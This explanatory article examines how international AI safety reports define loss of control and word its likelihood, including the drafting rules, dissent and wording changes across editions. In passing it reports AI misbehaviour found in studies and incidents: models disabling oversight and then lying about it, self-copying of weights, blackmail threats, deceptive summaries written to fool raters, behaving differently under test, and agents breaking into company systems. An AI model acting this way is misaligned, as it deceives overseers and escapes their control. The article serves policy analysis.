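# How multi-country scientific reports word the risk of losing control of AI

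## What are these reports, and what do they mean by loss of control?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Experts from many countries write and review it, chiefly for ministers and officials who make AI policy. One risk it covers is loss of control, meaning the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The report has to describe this risk even though researchers disagree sharply about how likely it is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction.

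### Who produces the reports, and for whom

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the attending governments called for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Université de Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice updated since its publication, dates the interim version to May 2024 and the first full report to January 2025. Two shorter "Key Updates" followed in October and November 2025. Bengio explained in the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) that the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication to keep pace. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, before a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's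 *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). That edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

Governments take part mainly by nominating people. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) announced *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website and counted 29 countries that had each named a representative to its Expert Advisory Panel. The United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, also named representatives. The countries include China, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, although many of the report's writers and reviewers work at American universities and companies.

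The Expert Advisory Panel comments on the text, but a separate team of more than 30 people writes it, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. The Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society then read a consolidated draft. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products are part of its subject. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate and, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had full discretion over the content.

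The reports do not recommend policies. Their stated aim is to help governments through what they call the "evidence dilemma": acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN's scientific panel on AI described much the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Research cannot settle which error is worse, because that depends partly on how much a country values the benefits of AI and how much risk it will accept. In their chapter on loss of control, for instance, Bengio and colleagues point out that keeping AI systems out of critical settings may forfeit some of their benefits, while letting them in may raise the risk if safeguards fail, and they leave the choice to the reader. The reports probably also avoid recommendations for diplomatic reasons,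 since governments with rival interests can more easily support a common description of the evidence than a common set of instructions.

Science and policy are not completely separate here, because someone has to choose which risks to assess, and that choice directs attention. The 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It kept loss of control but dropped topics such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 report had covered.

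Two other bodies do comparable work. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in August 2025 to give all member states a common scientific source on AI. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and their reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" (UN panel, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Bengio is also one of the panel's two co-chairs, so the two AI assessments are less separate than their different mandates suggest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research since 1988 for governments, which approve the Summary for Policymakers of each report line by line.

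### The February 2026 definition

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as ones in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

A case counts as loss of control only if it meets both conditions. If a criminal gang steals a model and uses it for fraud, the developer has lost control of it but the gang has not, so this is misuse. The condition on recovery excludes ordinary malfunctions. An early version of one leading chatbot produced a message telling a user that it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. Nobody intended this, and Bengio and colleagues count it as misalignment, their term for a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. It was not a loss of control, because the company could still change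 the chatbot or switch it off.

The wording varies between editions, and a little even within the 2026 edition. Its executive summary says there is "no clear path to regaining control", which is looser because a path can be unclear for a week and then turn out to be easy. In September 2026, the UN panel defined loss of control more broadly, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, however hard it would be to recover. An event that counts as a loss of control under the UN panel's definition can therefore be a serious malfunction under the 2026 edition's.

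Neither definition specifies how much harm follows. Bengio and colleagues note that the scenarios in the research literature vary in severity, spread and speed, and that some experts give credence to outcomes as bad as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Their chapter concentrates on the severe scenarios.

For a scenario of this kind to occur, they argue, three things have to coincide:

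- **Capabilities.** The system must be able to undermine human control. Relevant abilities include planning and acting over long periods, deceiving the people who check it, recognising when it is under test, and copying itself to other computers.
- **Propensity.** It must also tend to use those abilities harmfully. Someone might instruct it to, but the more common worry is misalignment that arises in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot: it had learned the wrong goal.
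- **Deployment.** People must put the system somewhere it can do damage. An agent with access to cloud computing and permission to run code has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

Much of the dispute about how likely loss of control is concerns these conditions. Researchers who accept the same test results can still disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, or where companies will deploy them. Some sceptics hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

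### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, AI systems undermine oversight, for example by hiding what they are doing, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, stop checking the results, and in time can no longer manage important functions without them. This can happen even if every system does what its operators asked.

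Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and say so in a footnote. They discuss part of the passive kind under risks to human autonomy, where the evidence comes from studies of people. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants worked with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. In a clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. These are modest effects on individuals, far short of a society that cannot run itself, but researchers can measure them now in ordinary workplaces.

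The distinction between passive and active loss of control affects how to read any statement about likelihood. Readers who have the passive kind in mind may find it odd that experts call the risk hypothetical, while those who think only of machines that resist shutdown may not count over-reliance as loss of control. In the February 2026 edition, the statements about likelihood refer to the active kind.

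### Likelihood, severity, confidence and agreement

Suppose a family asks three tree surgeons whether the oak beside their house will fall this winter. Likelihood is the chance that it falls. Severity is how much damage it would do, from flattening a fence to crushing a bedroom. Confidence depends on how good the evidence for an estimate is. A surgeon who has drilled into the trunk has better evidence than one who looked at it from the road. Agreement is whether the three surgeons give the same answer.

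Each can vary without the others. All three tree surgeons may agree after only a glance from the road, with very little evidence. A surgeon who has drilled into the tree may be highly confident that the chance is low. "We can't tell" doesn't mean "it's unlikely", although a family fond of its tree may take it that way.

On loss of control, the February 2026 report is clearest about severity, which it puts as high as extinction. It gives no number for likelihood. Bengio and colleagues express low confidence and explain why. They describe a laboratory test in which researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs"; the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to new servers.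 But the models of that time could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and agents lost track of longer tasks. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not cause loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to determine whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would grow into something that could. They also reported poor agreement among experts.

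A phrase becomes hard to interpret when it has to cover several of these at once. Bengio and colleagues sum up loss of control as "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They base this on disagreement among experts, which they describe in the sentences just before, but "uncertain likelihood" sounds like a description of the risk itself. From the phrase alone, an official cannot tell whether most experts think the probability is small, whether a few think it is large, or whether nobody has a sound way to estimate it.

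Another passage mixes likelihood with severity. In it, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so grave. Two experts who both put the chance at one in a hundred could fall into different groups, because one in a hundred is improbable in everyday speech but far more than most people would accept for the extinction of humanity.

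The IPCC formally separates some of these by expressing likelihood and confidence on different scales, in words with fixed, published meanings. Bengio and colleagues use no such scale for loss of control, so readers have to work out from context which of the four a sentence is about.

### The drafting problem

Suppose the three tree surgeons had to sign a single letter. One puts the chance of a fall at one in a hundred, another puts it at one in three, and the third refuses to give a figure. They could average the two numbers, but none of them believes the result. They could give the range, but it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to fell the tree. They could write "The tree may fall", which all three would readily sign because it is compatible with nearly every view. Or they could write that they disagree and explain why, which is accurate but leaves the family to answer the question.

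An international panel faces the same choice, with more signatories and a harder question. Its members disagree, but they have to settle on one text that helps governments judge how seriously to take the risk. Because they have to agree on the wording, a sentence about likelihood may be one that no contributor would have written alone. The procedures for the International AI Safety Report lean towards describing the disagreement. The UK government notice calls for an account of where and why experts differ, alongside efforts to reach a consensus. The 2026 edition also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government.

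In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests had broken into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel added that stopping these agents did not show that people would keep control of more capable ones.

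## Who settles the wording of the International AI Safety Report when its panel disagrees?

The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, settles the wording. He may accept or refuse any comment on a draft, including comments from the experts whom governments nominate to the Expert Advisory Panel. A panel member who still objects at the end can ask for a note of the objection in the published text. One member did so in the interim report of May 2024. The contents pages of the two full editions since then list no further dissent.

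### The rules of February 2024

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, published on 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, sets out the procedure in 33 numbered paragraphs. In a press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, officials named the IPCC as one of their models, and Bengio promised that the countries behind the summit's declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". The rules give those countries a smaller role, in which governments nominate the panel's members and the panel advises.

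Paragraph 8 matters most for a subject like loss of control. It begins, "Reports should clearly state where expert consensus exists". It also requires reports to explain "where and why there is disagreement" in the field as a whole and to describe the debate objectively. If researchers are split over how likely loss of control is, the writers must describe the split and its causes, even if all the panel members share the same opinion. A separate procedure covers disputes within the panel about the text.

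Paragraph 17 gives the Chair final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". The Chair also appoints the senior advisers and presides over the panel's meetings. The Chair exercises much of this power before drafting begins, since choosing who writes a chapter on loss of control influences its content.

The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being drafted, and its members comment on drafts at these meetings. A Secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. These jobs are administrative, but whoever collates several dozen sets of comments has some influence over which ones look important.

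Paragraphs 31 to 33 deal with disputes:

1. The Chair and the Secretariat try to bring the panel's members to a consensus on the content.
2. If the panel has met and still has no consensus, the Chair makes the final decision.
3. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix.

The rules do not define consensus or set a threshold for it, and they provide for no vote or appeal. The Chair does not have to give reasons for a decision, and nobody has to publish the panel's comments. Only panel members have the right to a note of dissent, so a writer or senior adviser who thinks a sentence is wrong has no equivalent right.

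It is also unclear whether these rules still applied in 2026. Paragraph 15 limits the rules on organisation and disputes to the two versions of the first report, which became the interim report and the full edition of January 2025. Paragraph 14 calls for a review before any further report. By October 2025, four months before the second full edition came out, the UK government had recorded only one change to the web page that holds the rules, a new list of panel members. The page still described the option of noting dissent. The 2026 edition used either the rules that the UK had made for the first report or a revision that nobody had posted by then.

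The UK set the procedure unilaterally and gave the Chair full editorial control. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues counted this among the project's limitations in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024), a paper that came out of an expert workshop that July. They also listed the project's membership of only a few dozen countries, most of them rich.

Pouget and colleagues also made the best argument for the arrangement. Governments that help draft a text are more willing to accept it, but their involvement slows the work and can dilute the findings. Pouget and colleagues thought this a particular danger where uncertainty is great, such as when assigning likelihoods to future scenarios. A statement about the likelihood of losing control of AI is a clear example. They wanted independent scientists to keep leading a yearly report on advanced AI while the United Nations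 built a slower, broader process with deep involvement from member states. They doubted that one institution could do both jobs.

The arrangement relies heavily on the judgment of the Chair, Bengio, who has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Sceptics who find the chapter on loss of control too alarming may suspect that his opinions influenced it, while readers who find it too mild may suspect that he gave way to reluctant governments. Readers can't check either suspicion because the comments and reasons are not published.

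### An invented sentence goes through the procedure

In a hypothetical case, a draft chapter contains the sentence "Loss of control is unlikely before 2040." Panel member A wants to change "unlikely" to "very unlikely". Panel member B wants the sentence deleted because there is no accepted method for estimating the probability.

The Secretariat puts both comments into one document and sends it to the writers and the Chair. At the panel's next meeting, neither member changes position. The Chair proposes a replacement: "Experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely before 2040." Member B accepts it. Member A complains that it gives a minority worry the same weight as the majority view.

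The replacement appeals to a Chair because it fulfils the duty in paragraph 8 and most members can accept it whatever their own estimate is. But members still disagree about how to describe the number of experts who hold the view. Member A would sign "A minority of experts consider loss of control likely", and Member B would accept "Many experts". The Chair picks "Some experts", which is compatible with almost any distribution of opinion, and the writers put it into the near-final version.

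Member A can now ask for a footnote saying that the report gives a minority view too much weight. Member A can also let the matter drop, perhaps because the ministry at home does not want a public dispute or because a footnote does not seem worth the effort. If Member A lets it drop, the published report contains no trace of the disagreement, and readers cannot tell the disputed sentence from one that the whole panel accepted from the start.

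### Ireland's two notes

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) has a separate page for differing views near the end. That page contains only two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the Irish government's nominee.

The first concerns tone, which Seoighe found "excessively negative". Seoighe acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as not predetermined, but said its language could still make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. This could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

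In the second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, from both a technical and a socio-technical perspective. Seoighe wanted the assessment to cover the range of regulatory approaches, as well as technical ones, that could reduce risks to society. Seoighe also asked for coverage of human rights assessments and how they can reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, and called their absence a significant omission.

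Neither note mentions loss of control. The first comes close, since passages on that subject are the most likely to leave a reader with a bleak outlook for humanity. Seoighe objected to the effect of the language, because officials who think that nothing will help may do nothing, but did not dispute a finding or propose a different likelihood. Pouget and colleagues took the note as a symptom of the report's broader focus on risks alone, when many countries and companies care at least as much about AI's benefits.

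The panel had 32 members at the time, from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The other 31 may also have had objections. The contributors wrote in the same report that they continued "to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. Nearly all of that disagreement remained anonymous. A printed dissent takes some effort and carries a name and a country, so the notes show which members felt strongly enough to object publicly but are a poor measure of how opinion on the panel divided.

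The January 2025 edition added an assurance to its opening account of the report's purpose that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications. This may have been a response to Seoighe, but any of the many other reviewers could have asked for it too. Seoighe had less success on human rights and education, as neither of the full editions has a chapter on them. The Chair decides the report's scope as well as its wording, and the narrower scope of the 2026 edition left human rights, fairness and privacy to assessments with a broader remit, such as the UN panel's.

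Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its contents, but the rules also allow dissent in footnotes, so either edition could still contain one. Seoighe was still on the panel in July 2025.

### How the 2026 edition went through review

Outside specialists reviewed the text of the 2026 edition before the panel of government nominees saw it. The panel then read the consolidated draft alongside 24 senior advisers, as well as reviewers from 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies and other industry bodies. Bengio and colleagues also thank dozens of researchers who commented informally.

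Bengio kept private companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence for the next edition because they do much of the relevant research. By January 2025 several leading developers were among the reviewers, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. Their comments are useful on subjects like loss of control, because some of the best evidence comes from tests that developers run on their own models, but they also have an interest in how dangerous those models sound.

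The panel's stated role became narrower. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the Chair on the content of the report, with no further limits. By the second Key Update, in November 2025, the UK government was adding a sentence under the panel's name stating that it "provided technical feedback only", and the 2026 edition repeats it. Read strictly, this allows a panel member to point out that the writers have misread an experiment but not to ask for a gentler tone, which is essentially what Seoighe requested in the first note. The limit seems hard to enforce, because whether "unlikely" is the right word for loss of control is both a technical question about evidence and a question that a government worried about investment would raise.

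Two of the drafters described the process in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an interview a week after publication. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, said that the UK's AI Security Institute was responsible only for delivery. He said the writers had contracts with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and the writing team decided on the content, with Bengio having the last word. Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, said that the writers were "not obligated to incorporate feedback from industry or from government". He gave the example of a very prominent AI organisation that was unhappy with a paragraph in the first chapter, which covers what AI systems can do, and failed to get it changed.

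This testimony is useful, but it comes from people with a stake in the report's reputation and covers a single paragraph on another topic. Casper added that the writers did have to take up comments from some of the project's own chairs, members and advisers. According to the published account, the writers consider all feedback and use it where appropriate. If "members" includes the Expert Advisory Panel, some government nominees had more influence than that account suggests, but Casper may have meant only the Chair and the lead writers. Clare offered to go into more detail about the review, but the host moved on. Neither drafter described a dispute within the panel or one about loss of control.

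### What "consensus" can mean here

The 2024 and 2025 editions carry a disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any individual contributor or of any government that supported the work. The Chair has authority over every word, but the Chair's job is to summarise a field. Paragraph 8 requires the Chair to print opinions that the Chair rejects and to describe the balance of evidence as the literature shows it. Still, the disclaimer was too strong, because Bengio presumably agrees with most of the report. The 2026 wording, "does not necessarily represent", is more accurate.

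The disclaimer limits the sense in which the report can be called a consensus. In the interview, the podcast's host suggested that the report was the closest thing on Earth to a scientific consensus about AI, and Clare agreed. That is a fair description of how widely the writers consulted, but it does not mean that the contributors all hold the views in the text or that they voted on it. When the writers report that experts agree on a finding, they are making a claim about the research community, which readers can check against the cited studies. The UK government's 2024 announcement that the panel would help "to build a broad consensus" described an aim for the panel's discussions. The panel can achieve that aim for a sentence about loss of control by agreeing to say that experts disagree.

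Publicity for the report tends to obscure the panel's limited role. The press release for the 2026 edition, which PR Newswire carried, described it as "backed by" the panel, and the UK government expects panel members to share and promote the findings in their own countries. The governments that nominated the members have not committed to accepting what the report says about loss of control, but a minister who hears that the panel backs it could easily conclude that they have. From the published procedure, a reader can conclude only that the writers thought a sentence about loss of control was a fair summary of the evidence, that Bengio approved it, and that panel members had a chance to object.

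### Why the United States is missing from the 2026 list

Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report and for the UK government's January 2025 edition. By July 2025, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, had taken the seat. The second Key Update, in November 2025, still listed 30 countries. The 2026 edition lists 29, and the United States is the only one no longer listed. The change is easy to overlook because Bengio and colleagues refer to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a total that includes the UN, the EU and the OECD.

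Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the report but declined to sign the final one. He did not say why, and the Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

American officials may have objected to something in the text, or the decision may have had little to do with it, since the United States also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Vice President JD Vance had made the administration's general attitude plain a year earlier, when he told the Paris summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). But that speech cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States still had a nominee on the panel five months later. Something changed after that, probably between November 2025 and February 2026, and the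 timing fits the wider withdrawal from international bodies at least as well as a dispute over wording.

The United States' refusal to sign had no formal effect on the wording. The 2024 rules do not ask governments for a signature, and the disclaimer states that the report need not represent any government's views. American comments on earlier drafts may well have affected the final text. Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, stayed on the list and objected in writing, so anyone can read the objection and judge its merits. The United States took its name off without publishing an explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the passages on loss of control had anything to do with it.

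## How has the report's statement on the likelihood of loss of control changed since 2024?

In each edition, the chapter on loss of control includes a statement about how likely experts think it is. This statement has changed twice. The May 2024 edition described three groups of experts: some found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and some saw it as a low-likelihood risk that still deserved attention. In January 2025, "low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood". The February 2026 edition described only two groups, with no separate group for experts who consider loss of control likely.

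No edition gives a probability for loss of control or the number of experts in any group. The changes in wording show how the writers chose to describe expert opinion, but are poor evidence that opinion itself changed. Over the same period, the writers also changed their definition of loss of control, their assessment of existing AI systems and their explanation of why experts disagree.

The quotations below come from the loss of control chapters in Bengio's interim report, the UK government's January 2025 edition, and Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 edition.

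| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced general-purpose AI agents" | "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible" |
| Likelihood | "implausible"; "likely"; "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration" | "implausible"; "likely to occur"; "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention" | "implausible"; "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" |
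| Current systems | "no significant loss of control risk" | "not capable of undermining human control" | "early signs of relevant capabilities", below the level needed |
| Reason for disagreement | "not yet an agreed-upon methodology" | "evidence concerning these factors is mixed" | "disagreements about future AI capabilities, behavioural propensities, and deployment trajectories" |

Both full editions begin the likelihood statement by noting that expert opinion "varies greatly", and end the chapter's key points by calling the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the first two editions, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over for the 2026 edition. In a passage on what is new since January 2025, Bengio and colleagues describe recent evidence about AI models. They do not mention the new definition or the new grouping of experts,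 and they give no reason for either.

### From three groups of experts to two

The first two editions do not support the conclusion that the cautious middle group had become more worried, though an official who read them in turn might draw it from the change from "low" to "modest". Neither edition cited a survey for its adjective or gave it a fixed meaning. In everyday English a low chance and a modest chance overlap, and either could mean 5%. The change may even have removed a little information, because "low" places the chance near the bottom of the scale, while "modest" only rules out the extremes.

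The time frame added in the January 2025 report is more informative than the new adjective. The body of the chapter ties the disagreement to active loss of control (the kind in which AI systems undermine oversight) "in the next several years". An expert who expects loss of control around 2060 could call it likely if no date is given, but implausible within this decade. The interim report's likelihood statement had no date, so the experts in its "likely" group could have had very different time frames in mind. The 2026 statement has no date either. The 2026 report states only that it is uncertain when the relevant capabilities might reach a level that poses significant risks.

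The merger of the groups in 2026 removed more information. Three experts might put the chance of loss of control at 1%, 20% and 70%. Under the 2025 wording, the expert at 70% belongs with those who consider it likely, the expert at 20% probably belongs with those who see a modest likelihood, and the expert at 1% could belong with either the modest-likelihood group or the sceptics. The 2026 wording puts all three in one group, as long as each thinks the risk deserves attention. For a risk this severe, even a very small probability could be enough to deserve it. A minister who reads only the 2026 statement cannot tell that some experts expect loss of control.

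The newer grouping has the advantage of dividing experts by a question that a government has to answer, which is whether to spend time on the problem at all. The older version mixed that question with the question of probability. It described only the low-likelihood or modest-likelihood group as thinking that the risk deserved attention, although the experts who thought loss of control likely presumably agreed. But the newer version's two groups leave out anyone who considers loss of control possible but too unlikely to deserve attention.

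Bengio and colleagues also divide experts differently in the body of the chapter than in its key points. In the body, one side considers outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, and the other considers them implausible. Someone who expects AI systems to escape control and then do serious but limited damage would count as concerned in the key points and as a sceptic a page later.

Bengio wrote in the foreword to the 2026 edition that it presents more specific scenarios and forecasts, using new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters. The loss of control chapter does not forecast how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues write there that researchers still lack, among other things, better estimates of uncertainty about future capabilities and propensities.

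### The definition changed too

Two likelihood statements are comparable only if they are about the same event, and the event changed with each edition.

The interim definition concerned society's ability to restrain AI agents, "even if it becomes clear they are causing harm". If one government ran a fleet of AI agents that obeyed it completely and that nobody else could stop, a reader in 2024 could reasonably have called this a loss of control, since society at large could no longer restrain the agents. The January 2025 definition excluded this case by requiring that the systems operate outside *anyone's* control. It also covered general-purpose AI systems of any kind, not only agents, and added a condition about recovery.

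The 2025 definition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a looser phrase that the executive summary of the 2026 edition still uses. In some cases, though, this condition is stricter than the definition in the 2026 chapter. Suppose that people could stop a group of AI systems from copying themselves only by shutting down most of the world's data centres for a month. The 2025 definition would exclude this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, while the 2026 definition would include it because that path is extremely costly.

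An expert whose beliefs had not changed since 2024 could therefore give three different probabilities, one for each definition. The changes in definition also make the move from "low" to "modest" harder to interpret. The 2025 definition was narrower than the interim one in most respects, and a narrower event is usually less probable. If both words reflected the views of the same experts, their concern would have grown by more than the wording suggests. But the writers did not say that they had asked the same experts, or any experts.

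The report's description of severity also changed. The interim chapter's key points mention "high severity" without describing it. Since January 2025, the first key point has stated that some experts give credence to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The first two editions also said that a permanent loss of control over some systems need not be a catastrophe, because computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse. The 2026 chapter still says that scenarios vary in severity, but it omits this comparison and gives no other example of a loss of control that society could live with.

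### Verdicts on existing systems

All three chapters also state that the AI systems of their day could not cause loss of control, but they describe differently how far those systems were from being dangerous.

The May 2024 report described broad agreement among experts that known AI systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because their capabilities were too limited. Elsewhere in the chapter, it called the risk negligible. The January 2025 report also described agreement among experts and found no "meaningful risk" of active loss of control. But it added that AI systems had recently begun to show rudimentary versions of some of the abilities needed to undermine oversight. Its main example was o1, then OpenAI's newest model. An outside research organisation commissioned by OpenAI tested o1 and concluded that it had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means pursuing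 a goal by evading human oversight.

By February 2026, the report had moved the "early signs" into its statement about current systems. This made the statement more useful as a warning, because "no significant risk" describes the danger at a single moment, not whether it is changing. Readers of the 2026 statement learn that the abilities exist in an early form and that the remaining question is how much further they have to develop. Bengio and colleagues supported this by noting that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

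In the first two editions, this statement was one of the few points about loss of control on which the writers reported that experts agreed. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues make the statement themselves without mentioning agreement, so a reader can't tell whether experts still agreed. They also leave the threshold unclear. They write that existing capabilities are below the level that would enable loss of control, but also that experts do not agree on what combination or level of capabilities would enable it.

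When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". The outlet, which covers AI, listed deception, cheating and models' awareness of their own situation among the new findings. His remark fits the "early signs" wording, but he was talking about AI models and did not offer it as a reason for redrafting the sentence. It was also a little imprecise, since the report had already described rudimentary forms of such behaviour a year earlier.

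The statement about current systems goes out of date faster than anything else in the chapter. The January 2025 edition was completed on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI announced that a newer model, o3, had scored well above all earlier systems on tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio, the report's Chair, added a note at the front that named loss of control among the risks to which these results might be relevant. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the report's risk assessments were written, and said it was not yet known whether the advances posed major new dangers.

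The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in October 2025, did not repeat or replace the January statement on likelihood. Its section on "monitoring and controllability" dealt mainly with models that can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. This makes it harder to predict what a model will do after release, and the update concluded that it "potentially raises the risk" of people losing control of AI systems. The update did not say how high the risk was or how much it might have risen. The same section cited research that found these abilities too unsophisticated to cause harm in actual use, and noted that most of the evidence came from theory and laboratory experiments.

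The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November, covered risk management practices. It introduced the more accurate disclaimer, with the word "necessarily", that the 2026 edition also uses.

The February 2026 assessment relied on laboratory tests in which models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. It was out of date within months. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that a real system that summer had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to do so.

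### Why experts disagree, in three versions

The interim report explained that there was no agreed way to assess how likely loss of control was, or when AI systems might acquire the relevant capabilities. It added that expert opinion could offer some guidance in the meantime but could not replace research. On this account, the disagreement is partly a measurement problem and could last until somebody finds a method that both sides accept.

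The January 2025 report discussed the evidence instead. It said that the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems will develop the necessary capabilities and whether some systems would use them to undermine control, and that the evidence on both was mixed. Some evidence suggested that training an AI system towards the right goal becomes harder as the system grows more capable, because more capable systems were, at least in some settings, more likely to discover unwanted behaviour that their training rewarded by mistake. As an example of such a mistake, the report cited a study in which people had limited time to rate an AI system's summaries of texts. The system learned to write summaries that were increasingly convincing and increasingly false, some with invented quotations that the raters believed. However, developers had used human feedback to substantially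 reduce some kinds of misbehaviour, such as offensive outputs.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different expectations about capabilities, propensities (how systems will tend to behave) and deployment. Deployment was new to this list, and the January 2025 report had mentioned it only as a qualification, noting that the capabilities a system would need depend on where people use it and what safeguards are in place.

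This explanation comes close to restating the problem, because if loss of control requires three conditions, people who disagree about its likelihood must disagree about at least one of them. It does help identify which one. Suppose two experts both put the chance that AI systems will become capable enough at 80%, and the chance that people will deploy a dangerous system where it can do harm at 90%. One puts the chance that a capable system would have a harmful propensity at 50%, and the other puts it at 5%. Multiplying the three figures gives about 36% for the first expert and 3.6% for the second. The tenfold gap comes entirely from their views on propensity, so more tests of capabilities would not narrow it.

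The 2026 explanation also resembles one in the interim report. Its executive summary attributed disagreement about several future risks, including loss of control, to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what steps society would take to limit the risks and how well those steps would work. The 2026 list of three omits society's response, although some of the sceptics Bengio and colleagues describe are sceptical because they expect monitoring to work.

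### How the writers put disagreement into sentences

The writers of all three editions rely on a few drafting devices that allow people with different views to accept the same text.

The report most often attributes views to unnamed groups, such as "some experts", "others" or "a subset of researchers". Readers of the likelihood statements learn that a view exists, but not who holds it or how many do. In the body of the 2026 chapter, Bengio and colleagues partly make up for this by citing six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it is not, so readers can look up the authors. But the number of works is weak evidence of how many experts hold each view, and the January 2025 likelihood statement has no references.

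Reporting what a group believes also leaves room for interpretation. In 2023, several hundred AI researchers and others signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim report cited the statement but cautioned that the signatories had not explicitly referred to loss of control. Eight months later, the next edition stated that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. The later description is probably true of many signatories, but the earlier one is easier to check against the statement's text, which had not changed.

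Conditional sentences allow a report to be definite about a consequence without saying whether the condition will be met. The best example is in the January 2025 chapter, which argues that if AI progress is extremely rapid, it is impossible to rule out that AI will develop capabilities sufficient for loss of control within several years. If progress is slower, the chapter considers such capabilities unlikely in that period. This is the closest any of the chapters comes to giving its own statement of likelihood, since it uses the word "unlikely" and gives a rough timeframe.

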